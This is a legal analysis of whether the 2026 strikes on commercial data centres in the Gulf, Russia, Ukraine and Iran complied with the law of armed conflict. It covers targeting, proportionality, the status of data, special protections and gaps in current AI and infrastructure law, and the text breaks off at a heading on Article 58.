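### The reasons governments gave in 2026

Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guard struck Amazon's sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. As Klonowska and Schmitt point out, an attacker must establish that role before attacking. The phrase may be a clumsy translation, and they think it more likely that Iran attacked because the United States or another enemy might have been using the buildings. That would be a case of doubt, in which the presumption protects the buildings unless Iran had much better information than it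 has made public.

Moffet and Travers conclude that the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt are more cautious. They say the strikes were illegal unless the buildings were in military use or almost certain to be in future, but that public information doesn't establish how the buildings were being used. Their caution is particularly sensible about war crimes, which also require proof of what the attackers knew and intended. But the case that the strikes were illegal is fairly strong, because Iran's own explanation suggests that it was guessing.

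Iran's later list named 18 companies, but the law requires a separate finding for each building. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* identifies the same problem in Ukraine's campaign against the Russian retailer. An operation announced as part of that campaign disrupted the company's payments and customer service, which had nothing to do with drone components. The article treats this as evidence that the campaign was aimed at the company as a whole.

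Russia's defence ministry gave a better kind of reason when it said that Ukrainian data centres handled military intelligence. If that was true of a particular building when Russia struck it, the building very probably made an effective contribution to military action, and disabling it could well have brought a definite military advantage. But the ministry made the claim about data centres in general, so it could be true of only some of the buildings in Kyiv.

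The ministry's taunt about a "digital detox" suggests that it also wanted to deprive civilians of the internet. That aim would not by itself make a strike on a real military objective unlawful, but depriving civilians of the internet can't count as the required military advantage. Taking television channels off the air, as happened at Cosmonova, can't count either. According to CCDCOE, France accepts that a propaganda centre may be a military objective if it passes on instructions linked to the fighting. Ordinary entertainment and news channels don't pass on such instructions.

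Ukraine publicly justified striking Yandex as retaliation, which is legally the weakest of the three justifications. Article 52(1) of the Protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres don't entitle Ukraine to attack civilian ones in Russia. If Yandex's buildings were military objectives, Ukraine didn't need to justify the strike as retaliation. Under most governments' reading of the law, hurting the Russian economy wouldn't be sufficient justification either. Zelensky's explanation for the Wildberries strikes was more useful legally, because he alleged a specific military use that investigators could in principle confirm or disprove.

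Milanovic and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, examine Russia's and Ukraine's justifications. According to Коледа (2026), in *ВСУ нарушают международное право ударами по дата-центрам России*, Milanovic and Schmitt say that Ukraine's strikes may violate the law of armed conflict because Ukraine has not confirmed that the sites had a military use. Коледа writes for ANNA News, a pro-Kremlin outlet with an obvious interest in stressing criticism of Ukraine. But the criticism is consistent with the rules in Schmitt's July primer, which apply equally to Russia's unsupported claims.

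At Sasovo in Russia, the machine-tool plant next to Yandex's data centre serves defence firms and may well be a military objective, but sharing its grounds doesn't make the data centre one. Yandex's supercomputers might someday train models for the Russian army, but to justify an attack on that basis, Ukraine would need evidence that the army was going to use those particular machines. It would need the same kind of evidence for Sberbank's site in Balakovo if, as The Kyiv Independent reported, the site was still under construction.

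Moffet and Travers find too little information to decide whether the American and Israeli strikes in Tehran hit lawful targets. One of the data centres was reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard, according to SMEX. If the Guard used it for military communications or intelligence, it was almost certainly a military objective. But the Guard also has large commercial interests in Iran, so "linked" could mean anything from a command system to an investment.

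In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, O'Brien (2026) expects armed forces to regard data centres as legitimate strategic targets from now on. He may be right, but that doesn't make the strikes lawful. *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a study for the Norwegian Refugee Council, lists labelling objects too broadly as military objectives among the causes of civilian harm in current wars.

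Customary law can change if enough states act differently and accept the new conduct as lawful. So far, neither Iran nor Russia has claimed a right to bomb civilian data centres; both said their targets were helping enemy forces. In its Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a state which defends its conduct by appealing to exceptions within a rule confirms the rule, even if the defence fails. The greater danger to the rule is that other governments will stop objecting to implausible defences.

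## How must an attacker weigh harm to civilians who share the servers?

Even when a data centre is a military objective, an attacker may not strike it if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Deaths in the building count, and so do foreseeable deaths in a hospital whose computers stop working, but being unable to open a banking app does not. Governments disagree about whether to count the destruction of civilian customers' machines and files, which is the most predictable result of bombing a shared data centre.

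Under the proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker must estimate the civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects that the attack would cause. The attack is illegal if this harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". No treaty sets a numerical threshold for "excessive". Article 57 separately requires attackers to take feasible precautions against civilian harm, even when the harm would not be excessive.

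### Does damage to the civilian servers count?

The United States treats a building as a single object. Once military use makes it a military objective, the whole structure loses its civilian status, so an attacker need not count damage to it in the proportionality assessment. Israel takes the same view. In May 2021, after warning the occupants to leave, it destroyed the Jalaa tower in Gaza, a 12-storey block containing flats and the offices of the Associated Press and Al Jazeera. According to Mark Lattimer, director of the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights, Israel held that Hamas's use of part of the tower made all of it a military objective, which excluded the civilian offices from the assessment (*Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks*, Articles of War, Lieber Institute, 2026).

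In Just Security, Klonowska and Schmitt apply this view to Amazon's sites. If the buildings were supporting operations against Iran, the strikes would be lawful however many purely civilian servers they destroyed. The attacker would still have to count harm to people inside and damage to neighbouring buildings.

The ICRC agrees that the whole building can be a military objective, but holds that the attacker must also weigh the loss of its civilian parts and functions. Most of the lawyers and officers at a 2016 ICRC expert meeting shared that view. One of their examples was a single room sheltering 40 displaced people, where a soldier also hid weapons and sometimes slept. Most thought the room's civilian use could make an attack on it disproportionate, even if the attack killed nobody.

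In *Targeting Dual-Use Structures* (Articles of War, 2021), Schmitt argues against the ICRC's position. He says the proportionality rule covers damage to "civilian objects", and a building stops being one when it becomes a military objective. He also warns that the ICRC's reading could encourage armies to move into large civilian buildings, because a building would be harder to attack lawfully the more civilians used it.

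The ICRC's main argument is that, on the American view, a fairly minor military use of a building removes the rest of it from the assessment, however important the rest is. Cloud computing makes this worry more serious, since one rack of army servers could remove thousands of civilian machines from the assessment. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin argue that decades of increasingly broad attacks on dual-use objects, in which the United States played a critical role, have blurred the line between civilian and military objects and put civilians at great risk.

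The ICRC also relies on the case of the Old Bridge in Mostar, destroyed in 1993. In 2013 the trial judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal found that the bridge was a military objective but that destroying it was disproportionate, partly because residents of a Muslim enclave could no longer get food and medicine. The appeals judges later entered no conviction over the bridge and did not discuss proportionality. Schmitt argues that the trial judges were weighing the effects on people who needed the bridge, which he would also count. He is right that the case doesn't settle how to treat civilian servers inside a military objective.

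On the text alone, Schmitt has the better argument. But he isn't satisfied with the American view either, and proposes a compromise that, to his knowledge, no state has adopted. Under this compromise, if an attacker can identify and hit only the part of a building that the enemy uses, the other parts remain civilian. Otherwise, the whole building is the target. In a cloud data centre, where software moves work from machine to machine, the compromise would usually lead to the same result as the American view. It would help civilian customers most where the army rents a separate hall.

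States differ less in practice than in doctrine. Denmark follows the American reading of the law, but tells its forces to count the civilian share of a building when it is of "particular and direct importance to protected persons". Israeli military lawyers told Schmitt that their forces try to spare civilian parts as a matter of policy. An American targeting manual from 2013 requires commanders to balance the civilian need for a dual-use object, such as a power or telecommunications facility, against the military benefit of attacking it. The ICRC cites this in support of its own reading, while Schmitt thinks such passages refer only to indirect harm outside the target.

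Israel also counts damage to civilian property inside a building, such as furniture. That could matter in data centres where customers install their own equipment. A bank's own server might count as the bank's property, while an identical server that it rents from Amazon would be part of the building. Ownership might therefore affect the assessment, even though a patient whose records are on the server would suffer the same harm whoever owns it. Klonowska and Schmitt, however, regard servers as part of the military objective because they are probably fixed to the building and networked.

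Commanders also take a risk if they leave civilian damage out of the assessment. Lattimer notes that international judges have inferred from apparently disproportionate attacks that civilians were the real target. The International Criminal Court has held that an attack directed against civilians can be a crime even if it also served another aim. A prosecutor examining Russia's strikes on Kyiv would quote the Russian defence ministry's "digital detox" announcement.

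### Which harms count?

Technicians in the data centre count as civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. The first edition of the US Law of War Manual, published in 2015, said that harm to workers who knowingly entered a military objective, such as a munitions factory, would not make an attack disproportionate. Just Security reported that the Pentagon removed this statement in December 2016 after criticism. American commanders must now consider these workers and take feasible precautions to protect them.

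Both camps also count indirect harm if the attacker could foresee it. The ICRC's report quotes an American naval handbook that gives the example of a power station supplying both a headquarters and a hospital. A strike on a data centre can cause similar harm. If a patient dies because doctors lose access to test results, or because an ambulance arrives late after the emergency-call system fails, the death counts as harm from the attack. UNIDIR adds that humanitarian organisations may depend on the same connections.

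Failed payments are usually only an inconvenience, which everyone agrees an attacker doesn't have to weigh. Klonowska and Schmitt say that an attacker could ignore the trouble people in Dubai had with their bank accounts unless it eventually led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. A day without card payments wouldn't cause that, but two weeks might in a city where few people keep cash and poor families buy food daily.

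By this standard, most of the civilian harm that journalists reported from the 2026 strikes has little or no legal weight. Few reports linked any death to the loss of a computer service. On the American view, if the buildings were lawful targets, the loss of services alone would not make the strikes disproportionate. On the ICRC's view, the destroyed civilian machines and the services they provided would both count in judging proportionality.

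Experts at the ICRC's meeting agreed that general harm to business in a war zone is too remote to count. But most thought that damage to an object deserves more weight if the object has more economic value, so a working market shop counts for more than an abandoned garage. Servers that keep 500 small firms running should therefore count for more than idle spares, if they count at all. Some experts would not require a commander to estimate the firms' future earnings, because officers lack the expertise.

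Deaths from disease count as civilian harm if the attacker could expect them, for example when computers that control water treatment fail. Some of the experts would also count non-fatal illness, while others read "injury" as covering only violent physical trauma. They agreed that stress and fear do not count but disagreed about lasting psychological trauma. Lawyers have not settled whether the failure of a civilian computer system ever counts as harm when it has no physical effects.

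### What should an attacker foresee?

An attacker is responsible only for harm it should have expected. Klonowska and Schmitt point out that this is hard to judge for a data centre because information about the services it hosts is seldom public. One scholar quoted by the ICRC suggested looking ahead "days and weeks but not months and years". That would cover a hospital's first week without records, but perhaps not a cancer that doctors find a year late because the scans were lost.

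Counting only foreseeable harm could reward ignorance, because an attacker that knows little about a building can foresee little. The ICRC answers that planners must do everything feasible to get the information and must learn from earlier attacks. Buzatu adds that the duty to assess harm becomes more serious as more civilians depend on the building.

Moffet and Travers recall that a fire in 2021 at a Strasbourg data centre belonging to OVHcloud, a French provider, took more than 3.6 million web pages offline. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), a British charity, gives a conservative count of 27 attacks on data centres in 2026 by 17 October. Planners can draw on these events, so even an attacker that doesn't know which hospital uses which building can't plausibly say that it never expected a hospital to be affected.

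CEOBS is mainly concerned with pollution, which most coverage of the attacks has ignored. Data centres often stand in populated areas, and little is known about what people nearby breathe when one burns. Both camps count deaths and injuries from the smoke if an attacker can expect them. Additional Protocol I also bans attacks that would cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the natural environment, but a fire at one data centre would almost certainly not meet that threshold. Many lawyers would still count lesser damage to soil or water in the ordinary proportionality assessment.

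### Is data an object?

A strike can destroy files as well as machines, and the files may be worth much more. If data is legally an "object", the loss of civilian data is damage to a civilian object, and the attacker must weigh it. If not, the attacker does not have to weigh the loss itself, but must still count any deaths or injuries it would foreseeably cause.

Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a study for UNIDIR, found that only 11 governments had addressed whether data is an object under the law of war by the end of 2025. Seven, including France, Germany and Costa Rica, treat it as one, at least in some circumstances. Israel and Denmark do not, and two governments are undecided.

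The Israeli and Danish position follows the traditional meaning of "object" as something people can see and touch. Lindsay Freeman, of the Human Rights Center at Berkeley, objects in Articles of War's *Ukraine Symposium* (2023) that the law would then protect a medical file on paper but not the same file on a server. The ICRC likewise says that excluding essential civilian data, such as medical and tax records, would leave an important gap in protection.

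Amazon permanently lost customer data in Bahrain. On the Israeli view, such a loss would not count in the assessment of civilian harm. On the French view, an attacker who could expect the data to be destroyed would have to weigh that loss, and losing a country's only copy of its land register might count for more than damage to the building.

Israel and Denmark also treat a shared building as one target. Under either country's reading, a civilian customer's loss of a server and the files on it therefore does not count unless someone is physically harmed. A government that treats the whole building as the target but regards data as a separate civilian object might have to count the files in the same way that Israel counts furniture.

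### How do backups change the assessment?

Backups reduce both the civilian harm from an attack and its military advantage. If a hospital can switch to a copy in another region, losing the local data centre may disrupt its work for an hour instead of a week, and the expected number of deaths falls. If the army can switch too, the attacker gains less, so even modest civilian harm could be excessive.

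Backups reduce both the harm to civilians and the military gain from a strike, but the two effects don't cancel out, because armies and civilians often have different backups. Amazon's customers in the Emirates included banks that could not legally move their data abroad. An army with data in the same building might keep copies at its own bases. In that case a strike would do civilians a lot of harm and the army very little, which makes it hard to justify. A strike is easiest to justify when civilians have good backups and the army has none.

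An attacker planning several strikes must assess their combined harm to civilians. It can't assume that a hospital will switch to a second data centre if the attacker intends to destroy that centre the same night. After the first strikes on Amazon or Yandex, anyone planning another should also have expected that some customers had already used up their spare capacity.

### An invented example

Suppose a data centre contains 10,000 servers. An army uses 1,000 of them to run software that selects targets. Civilian customers, including six hospitals that keep their patient records there, use the other 9,000. Nobody works in the building at night, and it has no close neighbours.

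A strike would put the building out of action permanently. A hospital with a backup elsewhere would lose almost nothing, while one without would need ten days to rebuild its systems. The attacker's medical advisers estimate that each hospital without records would have 0.2 additional deaths a day. If two of the six have no backup, the expected number of deaths is

2 hospitals × 10 days × 0.2 deaths a day = 4

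The army would lose its targeting software for ten days if it had no backup, and for six hours if it had one. The ten-day gain is 40 times as long as the six-hour gain. Assume that no major battle is due in those six hours. Plausible answers under the two views would be:

| Who has backups | Expected deaths | Army loses its software for | If the whole building is the target | If civilian parts also count |
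|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four hospitals, not the army | 4 | 10 days | Probably lawful | Closer, but probably lawful |
| Four hospitals and the army | 4 | 6 hours | Probably unlawful | Unlawful |
| All six hospitals, not the army | 0 | 10 days | Lawful | Probably lawful |
| All six hospitals and the army | 0 | 6 hours | Lawful if six hours is a definite advantage | Probably unlawful |

The two views differ most clearly in the last row, where no deaths are expected. On the American view, the attacker has no civilian harm to weigh, so any definite military advantage is enough. On the ICRC's view, the attacker must justify destroying 9,000 civilian servers and interrupting the services they provide in order to delay an army for six hours.

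The army's share of the servers matters only on the ICRC's view. If the army used 60% of the machines, the attacker would have to weigh harm to 4,000 civilian servers instead of 9,000. On the American view, the result would be the same at 1% or 60%, as long as the building was a military objective.

Suppose a city keeps the only copy of its land register in the building. France or Germany would have to count the loss of the register as civilian harm in every row. Israel would have to count it only if the loss led to physical harm.

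The table makes the decision look more exact than it could be. The attacker would hardly know which hospitals had working backups, and the death rate is little better than a guess. At 0.02 deaths a day per hospital, the expected total for the two hospitals over ten days is 0.4, and at one death a day it is 20. A reasonable commander might accept 0.4 expected deaths to deprive the enemy of its targeting software for those ten days, but not 20. The law doesn't set the point between these figures at which the harm becomes excessive.

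### The duty to choose less harmful means

An attack can pass the proportionality test and still be illegal because the attacker had a less harmful way to achieve the same result. Article 57 requires attackers to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and call off an attack if they learn that the harm would be excessive. If several military objectives offer a similar advantage, they must attack the one that they can strike with the least danger to civilians. An army that runs the same software in a shared cloud building and at a remote base should therefore expect its enemy to attack the base, if striking either would have the same effect.

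If the attacker in the first row of the table could stop the army's software for ten days without interrupting the hospitals' systems, both the ICRC and the United States would consider bombing the building unlawful, because both count the four avoidable deaths. In the third row, nobody is expected to die. The ICRC would still require the less destructive option to spare the civilian servers, but the United States would not, because it regards those servers as part of the target.

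A cyber operation may be the less harmful option. Biggio and Kastelic conclude that if data legally counts as an object, an attacker may have to choose an operation that affects only military data over one that destroys the building. On this reading of the law, the operation must also be able to distinguish military from civilian data, and it would be indiscriminate if it spread uncontrollably through other customers' files.

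Governments disagree about whether an operation that causes no physical damage can be an "attack", and the proportionality rule covers only attacks. Of the 24 governments that had mentioned the term in their published positions, Biggio and Kastelic classify 12 as accepting that some of these operations can qualify, six as requiring physical effects, and six as leaving the question open. For a government that requires physical effects, deleting a hospital's records would not normally be an attack if nobody was likely to come to harm. Its forces would still have to take "constant care" to spare civilians.

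Article 57 also requires an effective advance warning, unless circumstances don't permit one. A warning would let technicians leave and give hospitals time to switch to backups, but it would also give the army time to move its software. So attackers will often say a warning would defeat the purpose of the strike. That excuse is weaker if the army's work depends on specialised machines it can't quickly replace.

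All these precautions depend on what is feasible for the particular attacker. A country with good intelligence and precise means of attack may have to spare civilian servers that a less capable one could lawfully destroy. Schmitt acknowledges that technologically advanced armed forces dislike this, but notes that the law already ties many duties to an attacker's capabilities. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether an attacker took every feasible precaution, because governments keep those capabilities secret.

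## Which protections do other civilian facilities have that AI infrastructure lacks?

In war, a commercial data centre has the same legal protection as an ordinary civilian building, and it loses that protection as soon as it becomes a military objective. Hospitals, museums, waterworks, dams and nuclear power stations are covered by extra rules, which lawyers call special protection. Some of these rules still apply after an army starts using the site, and some require the attacker to give a warning first. No treaty extends them to data centres. A data centre that stores a hospital's records can gain a little of the hospital's protection, but not enough to make the building safe from attack.

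Most of the rules are in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and Additional Protocol I. The 1954 Hague Convention and its 1999 protocol protect cultural property, and the Hague Regulations of 1907 have one article on undersea cables.

| Facility | Extra rule | When the extra protection ends | What a data centre can borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | All sides must respect and protect them at all times | Someone uses the hospital to harm the enemy and ignores a warning | Protection for the hospital's data and systems, but little for the building |
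| Cultural property | Armies must not attack it, or use it in ways that expose it to damage | Military necessity "imperatively" requires it; the 1999 protocol is stricter | Something, if the building mainly exists to keep an important archive |
| Objects needed for survival | No one may destroy or disable them to deny civilians food or water | They supply only enemy troops, or directly support military action and civilians would not starve or have to flee | Possibly something, if a waterworks cannot run without it |
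| Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations | No attack that could release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses | They give regular, significant and direct support to military operations, and only an attack can stop it | Nothing, unless it stands next to one |
| Undersea cables | An occupying army must leave cables to neutral countries alone | Absolute necessity | Nothing |

### Hospitals and their records

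A hospital keeps its protection until someone uses it to harm the enemy, for example by storing ammunition in the basement. Treating wounded soldiers doesn't count as misuse. Even if a hospital is misused, the enemy must normally give a warning and allow a reasonable time for the misuse to stop before attacking. A data centre has no equivalent protection, because the general duty to warn civilians before an attack doesn't require the attacker to give the army time to move its work out.

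Additional Protocol I reserves the protected status of medical units for those that do exclusively medical work. A health ministry's own data centre, holding only patient records, would have a fairly good claim to it. Amazon's and Yandex's data centres would not, because most of their customers have nothing to do with medicine. A site that only trains AI models would have even less of a claim, because it hosts no hospital systems.

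Hospital records are better protected than the data centre that stores them. No treaty on the law of armed conflict mentions data, but *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* (2026), by Wen Zhou, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, reports that discussions among states and experts have recognised that rules protecting particular objects and activities also cover the data they rely on. (IHL is international humanitarian law, and ICT stands for information and communication technologies.) The Tallinn Manual likewise extends the protection of medical units to their computers and data. Because the duty to respect a hospital covers more than attacks, deleting its patient records would be illegal even for a government that doesn't regard deleting files as an "attack".

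The protection of those records is much less clear when an army also uses the building that holds them. The Lieber Institute's article on dual-purpose objects divides a data centre into buildings and support systems, servers and network equipment, and data and applications, and says that an attacker must evaluate each of them. On that approach, a hospital's files could keep their special protection while the building around them became a military objective. An attacker might be able to spare the files in a cyber operation, but not in a missile strike. Zhou treats the application of special protection to data and computer systems as an open question. Most likely, an attacker must give the loss of medical systems a lot of weight but may still strike if the military gain is large enough.

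An army can't lawfully exploit this uncertainty by moving targeting software in beside hospital records to deter an attack, because the Protocol forbids using medical units to shield military objectives. If it did so anyway, the enemy would still have to weigh the expected harm to patients before attacking.

Hospitals also have a mark that attackers can see, the red cross or red crescent. The ICRC is developing a digital version, which would let someone operating on a network recognise the systems of medical and humanitarian organisations. The ICRC says the digital emblem "does not create new legal protections" and only identifies assets that the law already protects. It could stop a careful hacker from disabling a hospital's server by mistake. It would do much less against drones, because a drone pilot looking at a data centre wouldn't see it, and the provider may soon move the hospital's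 work to a different building.

### Archives, water supplies and dams

The 1954 Hague convention protects important archives, and buildings whose "main and effective purpose" is to keep them. A national library's own digital store might qualify. A cloud region where the library rents space almost certainly doesn't, since its main purpose is to rent out computers. The Tallinn Manual also leans against protecting a digital reproduction of an artwork if the original is safe or anyone can download another copy. A museum that keeps good backups may therefore weaken its legal claim to protection for any one copy, although it is far less likely to lose the collection.

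Moffet and Travers suggest that attacks on data centres may break the rule protecting objects indispensable to civilian survival, because software now manages supplies of food and water. They note that Dubai uses AI in a range of public services that depend on data centres. The argument is strongest in the Gulf, where cities get most of their drinking water from desalination plants. The Tallinn Manual gives it some support, since its experts thought that computer systems essential to running a drinking-water plant could be indispensable to survival, although the internet as such was not.

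However, Additional Protocol I forbids such attacks only when their purpose is to deny food or water to civilians or the enemy. An attacker who hit a data centre to stop banking apps, and accidentally cut off the water, would not break the treaty rule. The ICRC's wording of the customary rule, the rule that matters for Iran, omits that condition. Even under the broader wording, someone would have to show that the waterworks couldn't run without the data centre. This will often be hard to prove, because many plants have control systems on site and use the cloud for billing and planning.

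Unlike the other rules, Article 56 of the Protocol, on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, can forbid an attack even on a military objective, because a flood or a radiation leak could kill so many people. The article covers only those installations, and a burning data centre doesn't release anything comparable. Not every country accepts the article. The United States doesn't regard it as customary law, although the ICRC's study of customary law says that any attacker must at least take particular care.

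A data centre that counts as a military objective could gain protection from being near a dam or nuclear power station. Article 56 also protects nearby military objectives if attacking them could cause the same disaster as attacking the dam or station itself. Some AI companies want sites next to nuclear plants for the electricity, and in 2024 Amazon bought a data-centre campus beside the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. The rule wouldn't cover that campus, because the United States is not a party to the treaty, but it could cover a similar one in a country that is. Under the same article, governments should avoid putting military objectives near dams and nuclear plants, so an army that rented space there to gain protection would defeat the rule's purpose.

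### Undersea cables

Undersea cables resemble data centres more closely than hospitals or dams do, because private companies own most of them and each one can serve many countries. Treaties give them little protection in wartime. An 1884 convention requires states to punish people who deliberately break a cable, but it doesn't restrict states at war. The rule in the 1907 Hague Regulations applies only to cables that connect occupied territory with a neutral country, and it allows an occupier to destroy even those in a case of absolute necessity.

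In a 2024 resolution, which the ICRC's casebook reproduces in part, the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, whose members include governments, called on warring parties to protect civilian infrastructure that serves several countries. The resolution mentions the equipment that keeps the internet running, "including undersea cables and orbit communication networks". It doesn't name data centres, though a cloud region serving several countries would fit the description. The Conference asked only for protection consistent with the parties' existing legal obligations, so the resolution adds political weight to the law without changing it.

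Two years later, after the strikes in the Gulf, the ICRC added data centres to the list. Its July working paper, *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), says that cables, satellite networks and data centres all face a greater threat of cyber and physical attack in wartime.

### UN norms for cyberspace

In 2015 the UN General Assembly called on states to follow 11 norms of responsible conduct in cyberspace, which a group of government experts had drafted. Under one norm, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure serving the public. Under another, states should protect their own critical infrastructure. Each government decides for itself what counts as critical, so it can include data centres.

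These norms would have done very little to protect Amazon or Yandex. They are voluntary and cover only cyber operations. A state might violate one by disabling a cloud region with malicious software, but not by burning down the same buildings with drones. The main norm also covers only activity that is already illegal, so a government that considers its cyber attack lawful can say it has respected the norm.

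The norms still have some use in peacetime, when the law of armed conflict doesn't apply, because a victim can cite them as a shared list of things that states should leave alone. Governments that disagree about the details of international law can agree that disabling a hospital network is unacceptable.

The UN now has a permanent forum for these questions, the Global Mechanism on information and communication technologies in international security. It replaced a series of temporary working groups and held its organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive session in July. It decides by consensus, so any member, including Russia, Iran and the United States, can block a decision.

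At the July session, the ICRC asked the mechanism's thematic groups to look at better protection for civilian digital infrastructure, including data centres that military operations might reach, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*. UNIDIR had suggested in April that the mechanism could discuss protecting dual-use infrastructure and data.

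In its working paper, the ICRC also asks governments to agree on what risks military customers bring to a technology company's other users, and to separate military from civilian services where feasible. These requests are modest enough that a forum that needs everyone's consent could plausibly grant them. But the forum deals with cyber operations, which makes it an awkward place to negotiate protection for buildings against drones, and a delegation that dislikes the subject can say that missiles are outside the forum's mandate.

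### Civilian AI and infrastructure laws

European law contains many rules on data centres, and nearly all of them apply to the people who run them. The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that develop, sell or use AI systems. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its "physical infrastructure". This is one of the few legal duties anywhere that concern the buildings behind an AI model. It binds only the developer, so a foreign air force that destroys the building doesn't violate it.

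The Act also excludes AI systems that companies sell or governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on what the system is for, not where it runs. If a military system and a civilian hiring tool ran in the same data centre, the Act would regulate only the hiring tool. The Act therefore doesn't require anyone to disclose that the data centre has a military customer, which is what an enemy, or a hospital using the same data centre, would most want to know.

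A separate EU directive on network security, NIS2, covers cloud and data-centre companies directly. They must manage risks to their systems and their physical surroundings, keep backups and give the authorities an early warning of any significant incident within 24 hours. A companion directive on critical infrastructure deals with physical threats such as sabotage, but exempts digital infrastructure from most of its duties because NIS2 is supposed to cover it. Britain instead designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024.

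Laws like these can reduce the damage from an attack and let a government prosecute a saboteur in peacetime. They are much less useful for prosecution in a war between states, because members of the enemy's armed forces are generally immune from prosecution for acts that the law of armed conflict permits. Calling a data centre "critical" in domestic law also doesn't change its status under the law of armed conflict. An enemy may even learn from the designation which services a government most needs.

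### Rules on military AI

Rules on military AI bind or address armed forces, but they cover weapons and decisions and hardly mention the computers behind them. The US directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its 2023 version excludes cyber capabilities. The directive does not cover how American forces should treat an enemy's data centre or where they may run their own models.

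The political declarations have the same focus. In 2023 the United States drew up a legally non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and dozens of other countries have endorsed it. Under it, they should keep military AI within international law, test it properly and train the people who use it.

The Science Diplomat reported that governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed in November 2026 to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to produce a text, and the governments left open whether it will be binding. Such rules might restrict a drone that chose a data centre as its target without human confirmation. That restriction would depend on how the drone works, so the rules would not cover a remotely piloted drone that hit the same building.

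Rules on human judgement could protect data centres indirectly. Armies increasingly use AI to suggest targets, and a model may label a large building with heavy power use and good network connections as military. An officer who has to check the label may notice that the building belongs to a bank, but only if the officer has enough time and better information than the model was given.

### Is there a legal gap?

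Attacking a data centre that has no military customers, current or planned, is already illegal, so a new treaty could only repeat the ban. Just Security's analysis of the Gulf strikes concludes that their legality depends on familiar questions about what counts as a military objective and how to treat cases of doubt. Outsiders don't know what the machines were doing, and special protection wouldn't have given them that information. Iran said that Amazon's sites were supporting enemy forces, and an attacker can use the same kind of allegation to argue that a hospital has lost its protection.

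Governments have mostly taken this side of the argument. At a conference in Jordan on 7 December 2026, 133 states issued a declaration that commits them to making respect for the rules of war a political priority, according to the ICRC's *Declaration on Preserving Humanity in War* (2026). They identified the central challenge as implementation, not a lack of legal protections, as Xinhua's *High-level conference in Jordan adopts declaration on upholding laws of war* (2026) reports. They also promised to review their support for warring parties based on how well those parties obey the law. If they keep that promise, it could do more for data centres than a new rule, since an army that depends on foreign weapons or computing could lose them by breaking the law. But the declaration is about war in general, so it is weak evidence on data centres. Governments also have an obvious reason to blame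 implementation, since doing so doesn't require them to accept new limits.

The war in Ukraine supports the same conclusion more strongly. The World Health Organization has verified well over 2,000 attacks on health care there since February 2022, although hospitals have about as much legal protection as a building can have. The Kakhovka dam collapsed in June 2023 while Russian forces controlled it, most probably because they blew it up. This suggests that adding data centres to the list of specially protected sites wouldn't have stopped Russia from bombing them. It doesn't prove that special protection is useless, since nobody can count the attacks that commanders decided against.

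Moffet and Travers think existing law protects data centres more than many governments accept. They write that international law generally prohibits attacks on them, and that bombing one shared by military and civilian users may be indiscriminate because the explosion can't be limited to the military servers. If they are right, shared sites need little extra protection. But the United States and Israel treat the whole building as a single target, so in their view an attacker aiming at the building is aiming at a military objective. Better compliance can't settle this disagreement, because each side could fully comply with the law as it reads it.

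The case for a gap in protection is strongest for data. Governments that read the law narrowly don't require an attacker to weigh the loss of civilian files unless someone is physically harmed as a result. Biggio and Kastelic expect national positions to converge gradually, though probably never completely.

A harder question is whether a large shared data centre should have protection like that in Article 56, even when an army uses it. The article shows that governments can accept such a rule when an attack could have exceptional consequences. On the evidence so far, an attack on a data centre doesn't meet that standard. A burst dam can drown people within hours, whereas few reports from 2026 linked a death to the loss of a computer service. That could change if hospitals and water systems come to depend on a handful of cloud regions with no fallback. Protection would also attract armies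 looking for somewhere safe to put their software. Hospitals avoid much of this problem because their status depends on doing only medical work. To offer a similar assurance, a commercial cloud provider would have to turn away military customers or move them into separate buildings.

Describing a gap in protection is risky because an attacker can quote the description as an admission that the law permits what it did. The ICRC told a UN working group in 2025 that governments could either build a common understanding of existing law or negotiate another binding treaty, but that neither process should cast doubt on the protection civilians already have. The ICRC followed that advice in its July 2026 paper, where it asked governments for shared interpretations and practical precautions for data centres. It raised the possibility of new legal limits for a separate problem, cyber capabilities that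 act with increasing autonomy.

In April 2026, Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico, Switzerland and the ICRC published a draft document on how existing law applies to digital technology in war, after consulting governments and technology companies, according to Zhou. Agreement on when the law protects civilian data would close much of the gap in protection without a new treaty, if the governments that read the law narrowly join in. Israel and Denmark are among those governments, and so far neither has given any public sign of changing its reading.

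## What must host states and companies do to protect civilians?

A state at war must protect its own civilians from enemy attacks as far as it practically can. For data centres, this mostly means keeping military and civilian computing separate and making sure essential services have backups somewhere safe. These duties bind states, while companies answer to domestic law and their contracts, and much of what the ICRC asks of them is voluntary. If a strike succeeds, customers will probably bear much of the loss.

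### What Article 58 requires

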